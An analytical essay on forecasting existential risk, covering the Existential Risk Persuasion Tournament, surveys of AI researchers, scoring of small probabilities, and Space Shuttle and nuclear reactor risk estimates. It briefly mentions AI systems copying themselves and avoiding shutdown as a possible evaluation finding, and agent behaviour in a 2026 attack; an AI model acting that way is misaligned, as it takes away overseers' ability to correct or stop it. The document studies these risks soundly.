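The two groups differed more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how bad the catastrophe would be. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the rough chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, so the same calculation gives about 2%. They considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but about a fifth as likely to cause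 extinction.

The teams made similar arguments in writing. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and argued that an AI system would have little reason to use the resources needed to kill them. They also cited the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI. The other side listed ways AI might kill everyone, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that it might need to succeed only once.

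Another possible source of disagreement is when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what AI would do once it existed.

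The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Participants who commented on the announcement at least partly blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. One commenter also says that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out.

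The tournament's experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. Few people are experts on all three, so part of this pattern probably comes from a general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe.

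When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates.

#### Scoring forecasts for 2100

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the participant's score. The idea is that careful people who look at the same evidence should arrive at similar answers, so someone who can predict those answers probably understands the evidence.

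Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster can score well by understanding the group rather than the risk. Suppose a biologist believes that a risk is 10% but knows that most participants consider it exaggerated. She can predict a group median of 1% and get a high score, whatever the true risk is. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't reveal an error that the whole group shares.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risks. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Hadshar thinks these estimates would deserve more weight if reciprocal scores turn out to correlate with long-range accuracy, which nobody can know yet.

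The superforecasters may have scored high simply because they knew what other superforecasters thought. They predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts did, and did better only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasting with each other.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

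| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of school competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

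The four failed forecasts are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent failures would be, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. One wrong assumption about that speed could have made all four forecasts wrong.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts' median forecast was 60 times that amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

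Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Some of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly, which favours such methods. The social scientists in Grossmann's tournaments also failed to beat simple methods. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

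The institute had hoped that these short-range results would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but people who had forecast well up to 2025 were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who had forecast badly. The superforecasters' underestimates are some reason to think that advanced AI will come sooner than they assumed. However, when they were asked to assume AGI by 2070, their estimate of the risk rose only to 1%.

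### A longer argument between two groups

Because the tournament had changed so few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The participants read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

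An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability of this happening because of AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Part of this small change came from events outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

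The institute chose both groups for their opposing opinions, so the 20% figure doesn't represent typical AI experts. The project was useful because it ruled out some explanations for the groups' disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they were not just misunderstanding each other. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

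#### Looking for a deciding question

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. In the institute's example of a good crux, a person starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and she will raise it to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen. Her estimate will change either way, but its expected value is still 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If the expected value were different, she should change her estimate now.

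The most useful question for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress passed without such a finding. But for a typical pair of participants, the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were even less useful, so watching the job market is unlikely to settle the argument about extinction.

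One of the more informative questions was whether others in a participant's own group would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as evidence, though wanting to agree with friends could have the same effect.

#### What they disagreed about

The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 showed roughly that kind of behaviour, although the agents were not trying to survive.

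The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or widespread misery in that time. The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A large part of the gap between 20% and 0.12% is therefore a disagreement about whether the danger comes this century, and whether it would be extinction or something less final.

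Many of the sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys involve more people than forecasting tournaments, but respondents think for minutes rather than weeks. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results.

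AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across this and two other versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median may overstate how much researchers' concern grew, because people usually answer such questions with round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds.

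These figures are not comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction from AI, because the AI Impacts question has no deadline and covers humans permanently losing power as well as extinction. In its *FAQ*, which discusses the 2023 survey, AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but suspects the share is low.

The researchers also worried more about other harms than about extinction. In the latest survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Faster development of AI was preferred by 34%, and slower development by another 34%. Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half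 of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, although a different question and sample could also explain the change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent answers, from an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives by 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

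The "if" matters because an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that probability falling before 2050, means only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts and superforecasters agreed closely on these dates, although they had been far apart on extinction in 2022. This is further evidence that differing arrival dates are not the main reason they disagreed about extinction.

The institute also asked about AI killing at least 10% of humanity. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt its writer knows of to answer such questions. It concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still worrying.

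### Who answers

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the concern. For example, if people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would be about 34% of all the researchers invited, compared with 51% of those who replied. The true median would be below 10%. Their share could be as low as 5% only if almost all of them had replied, which is very unlikely.

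AI Impacts has some direct evidence that this bias was small in 2023, when 15% replied. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and it offered payment, which should attract people who don't care about the subject. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This shows that campaigners did not produce the result, but also that many respondents had barely considered the question.

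Other gaps in the sample may matter more. Leading companies publish less than they used to, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That would tend to make the forecast dates too early, but its effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess, since people who expect very powerful AI could be either hopeful or frightened about it.

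Selection can have a very large effect when people choose to attend an event about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used almost the same question as AI Impacts. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Selection is not the only explanation, because the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys.

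Interviews have the same problem. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented, which Palisade acknowledges. Their reasons may be worth hearing, but the average of their estimates would be a poor measure of what AI researchers think.

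### How the question is worded

AI Impacts asks researchers about the future of AI in two ways that should produce similar answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that by 2098 machines would be able to take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

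The questions about extinction produced a smaller inconsistency in 2023. One version asked about all future AI advances, and another asked only about catastrophes that happen because humans can't control AI. The second is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions. The gap still suggests that mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong raises people's estimates.

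Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers the criticism that the survey's framing inflated the answers. The strongest evidence for this kind of effect comes from an experiment the tournament's organisers ran on members of the public. They showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when people gave percentages, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

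One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, so someone who means "very unlikely" writes 1% or 5%. But the "1 in X" format could distort answers too, because it reminds people of lotteries and is an awkward way to express a probability such as 40%.

It is unclear how far this applies to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect would matter, such as one that reduced the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by a factor of ten thousand.

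AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant tiny probabilities. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and rounds to a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents gave answers well above 10%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. Their estimates would probably have been much lower if percentages were misleading people who hadn't thought about it. These are good reasons to doubt that the wording produced the whole 5%, but they don't show that AI researchers would give the same answer in the other format.

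The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once. A commenter on the announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing some people unlikely events as percentages and others common events as "1 in X". If the examples caused the difference, mentioning an unlikely event such as a lightning strike first could be enough to lower a survey's estimate of extinction risk.

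## Can past performance show whose small probabilities to trust?

Short-range accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament doesn't help a reader choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the experts' 3%, because it was unrelated to how high people's long-range estimates were. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, using a thought experiment to argue that no realistic track record could reveal that someone exaggerates small probabilities.

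### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

Suppose an exact forecaster knows the true probability of every event and always states it. A cautious forecaster does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They answer different sets of questions, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. How many questions must each answer before there is a 95% chance that the exact forecaster has the better average score?

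The answer, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Their reasoning for the logarithmic score goes as follows, with ε (epsilon) standing for the floor of 0.01:

1. The forecasters give different answers only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of the questions.
2. On those questions, the exact forecaster's average advantage is proportional to ε.
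3. Her average advantage over all questions is therefore proportional to ε × ε = ε².
4. Scores also vary by luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1 per question, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
5. Her advantage stands out only if √(0.1/N) is well below ε². N therefore has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million.

With the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to ε² on the questions that matter and to ε³ when averaged over all questions. N is therefore on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion when ε is 0.01.

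Including the constants that these figures leave out makes the task look even harder. The exact forecaster's advantage on the logarithmic score is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question, and the variance of each question's score is 0.25. If two forecasters answer N questions each, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25/N). To have a 95% chance of being ahead, the exact forecaster needs an advantage of 1.645 times that, which requires about two billion questions each.

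### When both answer the same questions

The number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. Someone who happens to get many events with probabilities near 0% or 100% will score well by luck, and this luck swamps an advantage of 0.000025. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. They tie exactly on 99% of the questions, and the comparison depends only on events whose true probability p is below 1%. On each of these:

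- If the event doesn't happen, the exact forecaster gains about ε − p on the cautious one.
- If it does happen, she loses ln(ε/p).

For an event with a true probability of 0.2%, she gains 0.008 if it doesn't happen and loses 1.6 if it does. Over every p from 0 to ε, her gains average ε/2 and her losses ε/4, so her mean advantage is ε/4, or 0.0025. Nearly all the variance comes from the few events that happen. They contribute the average of p × (ln(ε/p))², which is also ε/4, so the standard deviation is √(ε/4), or 0.05.

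Over n questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.05/√n. Her advantage of 0.0025 is 1.645 times this when n is about 1,100. (That calculation uses a normal curve, which is only roughly right when about five of the 1,100 events happen. The actual chance that she is ahead is about 93%, and a 95% chance takes about 1,400 questions.)

If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only one question in a hundred is about an event this unlikely, so the forecasters need about 108,000 questions in total, roughly 20,000 times fewer than two billion. Researchers who ask only about very unlikely events can skip the other 99% of questions.

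So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call a systematic overestimate of small risks "empirically undetectable". A larger overestimate is even easier to detect. In another of their examples, one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at one in a million. By the rule of three, if the first forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would be strong evidence that her probabilities were too high.

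But if none of the 300 events happened, that would be little evidence for the figure of one in a million. Someone who had given each event a probability of one in 10,000 would also have seen a 97% chance that none would happen. A record can therefore show fairly quickly that 1% is too high for some type of event, but it takes far longer to show how much too high.

### Which questions count

Having forecasters answer the same questions doesn't help if researchers judge them by their overall scores. If one forecaster says 52% whenever the true probability is 50%, he loses an average of 0.0008 on those questions, 32 times the average loss from the 1% floor. The cautious forecaster could easily get a better overall score than this person, however many questions they both answered, and still be much worse at judging small risks. Researchers have to score the unlikely events separately, and they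 need a lot of them. The tournament had only 172 questions, which would have been too few even if every one had been about an event with a probability below 1%.

For a forecaster's record to help us judge their estimate of a catastrophe, the questions they were scored on also have to resemble that catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who predicts, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at forecasting elections has no clear connection to aliens. They think the same is true of extinction from AI, although they accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about someone's future forecasts of them.

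Whether a forecaster's track record can show that her small probabilities are wrong depends on why they are wrong. If she avoids very low numbers out of caution, her forecasts about earthquakes or coups would reveal the habit as well as her forecasts about AI would. (Some people who build AI forecasting systems deliberately limit how extreme the systems' answers can be.) But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about earthquakes and still give AI a 3% chance of causing extinction because she has a mistaken view of how AI systems will behave. Her earthquake forecasts would not reveal that mistake, however many she made.

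Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events much more than overestimates, so they say it is rational for a forecaster who is unsure of a risk to choose the upper end of her range. This is only partly right, as their own footnote suggests. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% will get the best expected score by stating the mean, 0.505%. That is about half the upper figure and about 50 times the lower one, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability that follows from her beliefs.

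### The Space Shuttle

Rockets fail often enough to test some very small estimates. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

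Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been.

Both groups made estimates for the same flights, so their forecasts are easy to compare. The 24 successful flights before Challenger slightly favoured the managers, since such a run had a 79% chance at the engineers' rate and almost a 100% chance at the managers'. After a single accident, the record to date was nearly 800 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers'. After 135 flights and two losses, it was about 260,000 times as likely.

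The estimates for the space shuttle's main engines show how little a record without failures can tell us about a small risk. Feynman reports that managers put the risk from the engines on each flight at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers at the Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of that was almost 100% if the risk was 1 in 100,000, 64% if it was 1 in 300, and 26% if it was 1 in 100, so the flights weren't enough to decide between estimates that differed a thousandfold.

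#### Evidence available before the accident

People had reason to doubt the managers before the Challenger accident. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Because many of these rockets were new designs, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought careful selection and inspection might get it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. These rates were for a single rocket, and the shuttle's two boosters doubled the risk.

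In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes a safety study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid boosters. NASA knew about such figures but decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as a matter of "engineering judgment".

There were also near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints on several earlier flights. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

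The engineers' estimate deserved more trust because it was close to the record of similar rockets. Anyone could have seen this without knowing how well either group had forecast before, but no comparable record exists for an unprecedented catastrophe.

#### The reassessment

The engineers may also have been too optimistic. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to the space news site collectSPACE, the reassessment put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. (A later paper gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.) At those odds, the first 24 flights had only about a 7% chance of all succeeding. The people who made these calculations knew what had destroyed both shuttles, so the results are less certain than a count of accidents.

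Successful flights alone did little to make the shuttle safer. Hamlin found almost no improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The risk fell mostly in steps after the accidents revealed those dangers, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

NASA's estimates improved after Challenger but were probably still too low. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a contractor estimated the risk at 1 in 78 just after the accident and had lowered its estimate to 1 in 248 by 1996 because of improvements to the shuttle. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the actual risk with what a detailed analysis would have found at the time, without knowledge of later accidents. The actual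 risk was about five times higher than the analysis would have found before the 25th flight, and still about three times higher before the 87th, in 1997.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission produced the earliest official estimate for reactors by asking experts the probability of a severe accident in which both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Their answers were around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, but the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

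The next major estimate, in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people for three years. They used fault trees to work out how often pumps, valves and operators would fail together, and concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Commercial reactors of the kind they studied had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. By the rule of three, this record could show only that the rate was below 1.5% per reactor-year, a limit 300 times Rasmussen's figure, so any confidence that the rate was as low as he estimated had to come from the fault-tree analysis.

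According to an NRC history of the project, fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but their estimates were realistic only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important ways a reactor might fail. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that they couldn't prove they had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the estimated risk.

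Benjamin and colleagues compared the estimate with what happened over about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The comparison depends on how one counts:

| Method of counting | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate | Ratio to Rasmussen's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
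| Each melted reactor at Fukushima separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Only the early period, up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only accidents from causes known in 1975 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

Counting Fukushima as three meltdowns gives the right rate of melted cores, but it exaggerates the evidence against Rasmussen because one tsunami caused all three. The early period looks worst partly because it ends with an accident. The last row relies on Benjamin and colleagues' judgement that only Fukushima came from a known risk, which they note some people would dispute. That row also excludes the failures that count most against the estimate, even though someone deciding whether to live near a reactor cares about unknown causes too.

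Another dispute is about which reactors to include. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about one in five, so the American record is compatible with his estimate. The team also warned against applying their figure to the reactors of the year 2000, because they expected later reactors to be safer. That expectation makes the higher rate since then harder to excuse.

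If Fukushima counts as one accident, the world's reactors had three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least that many was about 4%. Reactors have since run for roughly another 5,000 reactor-years, apparently without another core melt, so the ratio of actual to predicted melts has fallen from four to about three. Rasmussen's team said their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and a review panel told the NRC in 1978 that this greatly understated the uncertainty. The worldwide rate is nevertheless within a factor of five of the estimate. Rasmussen's team came much closer than the shuttle's managers, who were wrong by a factor of about 1,500 over the whole programme.

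Analysts can also foresee how accidents will happen without knowing how often. A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, examines a claim that Rasmussen's analysis correctly predicted several details of Three Mile Island that earlier experts had missed. Benjamin and colleagues say the accident became a core melt mainly because the control room had poor instruments, a factor the analysis had left out. Both could be true, since an analysis can include most of the steps in an accident but omit the one that makes it much more likely.

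The NRC later studied five American plants in more detail. By then engineers had discovered new ways for reactors to fail and new ways to recover. The new failures included several systems failing from a shared cause. The NRC advised caution about any estimated core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties in the analysis.

### Are underestimates typical?

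People examined these estimates because disasters happened, so the cases may exaggerate how often people underestimate small risks. Suppose engineers estimate a yearly accident risk of 1 in 1,000 for each of many machines. The true risk is 1 in 100 for half of the machines and 1 in 10,000 for the other half, so the engineers are too low as often as they are too high, by a factor of ten each time. About 99% of the accidents will still happen to machines whose risk they underestimated. An investigator who studied only accidents would conclude that engineers almost always underestimate risk.

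Benjamin and colleagues conclude that unknown or underappreciated dangers commonly add four or five times as much risk as the known ones. This may be too high for engineering in general, because they deliberately chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses. For other rockets, they estimated the known risk from how each rocket's failure rate fell over time, so these results don't test anyone's forecasts. The total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and three times for the American Atlas.

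For the Delta rocket, they found almost no gap between estimated and actual risk. Its engineers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed on five of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the unreliable parts. This suggests estimates are more reliable for a machine when most of the ways it can fail have already occurred in its predecessor. In the new programmes, the total risk typically fell by half over about 40 flights as engineers found and fixed faults. A technology that could cause human extinction is more like a new rocket than like Delta, except that people couldn't learn from an extinction and try again.

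At least one large error went in the opposite direction. Jones describes a NASA analysis that gave the Apollo Moon programme less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped calculating them. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon and brought them home on six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

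The forecast may have been reasonable for Apollo as it was at the time. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, NASA changed the spacecraft and made safety a concern at every level. Jones thinks NASA's decision to abandon risk analysis during Apollo later led it to accept a dangerous design for the shuttle, which, for example, gave the crew no means of escape. If he is right, overestimating Apollo's risk indirectly led to a severe underestimate of the shuttle's.

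A fair test would start with all published estimates below some threshold, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, and follow all the machines they cover, including those that never failed. If the estimates are right, the expected number of accidents is the sum of the stated probabilities, so 2,000 machines with a stated risk of 1 in 1,000 a year should have about two accidents a year. Worldwide reactor statistics come closest to such a test, because they include hundreds of reactors that never had a serious accident, and they suggest that the estimated risk was modestly too low. But they cover only one industry, and researchers chose to compare its record with an old estimate partly because of its famous accidents.

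### Calibration at low probabilities

Calibration checks usually pool all of a forecaster's predictions, which can hide errors about rare events among thousands of ordinary ones. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to check the extremes separately and tests it on forecasts of European rainfall.

A rainfall forecaster can misjudge how often extreme rain falls or how heavy it is. If she gives each of 10,000 days a 1% chance of more than 50 mm of rain, about 100 of them should exceed 50 mm. She could get this right and still be wrong about how much rain falls on those days, for example by expecting 60 mm when 150 mm is common. Similarly, someone might be right about how often pandemics occur but badly wrong about how many people the worst ones kill.

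In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues address the same problem at an earlier stage. They train statistical and machine-learning models differently so that the models' forecasts of extreme weather are better calibrated. Training normally rewards a model for its average score, and rare events contribute little to that average.

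This research is useful where extreme events are rare but recur regularly. A weather service can collect 10,000 daily forecasts from 100 places in little more than three months, although one storm that hits many places provides less evidence than a separate storm in each. Nobody can collect that many comparable forecasts about engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts. More of its tournament's questions will also have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

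## Does a poor forecasting record justify lowering estimates of catastrophic risk?

A poor forecasting record justifies lowering an estimate of catastrophic risk, but only towards the probability a reader would have given without hearing the forecast. The cut can still be large. If a reader thought a danger had a 0.1% chance of being real, and a forecaster with a bad record puts it at 10%, the reader may reasonably end up much closer to 0.1%. The disagreement is then mostly about the basis for the reader's original estimate.

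### The case for lowering

In his 2017 post, Howard called the record wretched, but he also gave a specific reason to doubt predictions of a "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Kurzweil, who had long predicted one, cited the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Howard accepted that memory and computing speed had grown in a similar way, but doubted that anyone could extrapolate from them to how sophisticated AI would become, and asked whether there was any measure of sophistication to plot on a graph. This argument is better than citing past failures alone because it identifies the step where the forecast might fail.

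Most people who now make predictions decades ahead have no track record yet, so Luu also asks which methods failed in the past and whether today's forecasters use them. The futurists he reviewed typically applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about each subject, were very sure of themselves, and relied on assumptions they had no evidence for. He expects new forecasts with the same weaknesses to fail at a similar rate.

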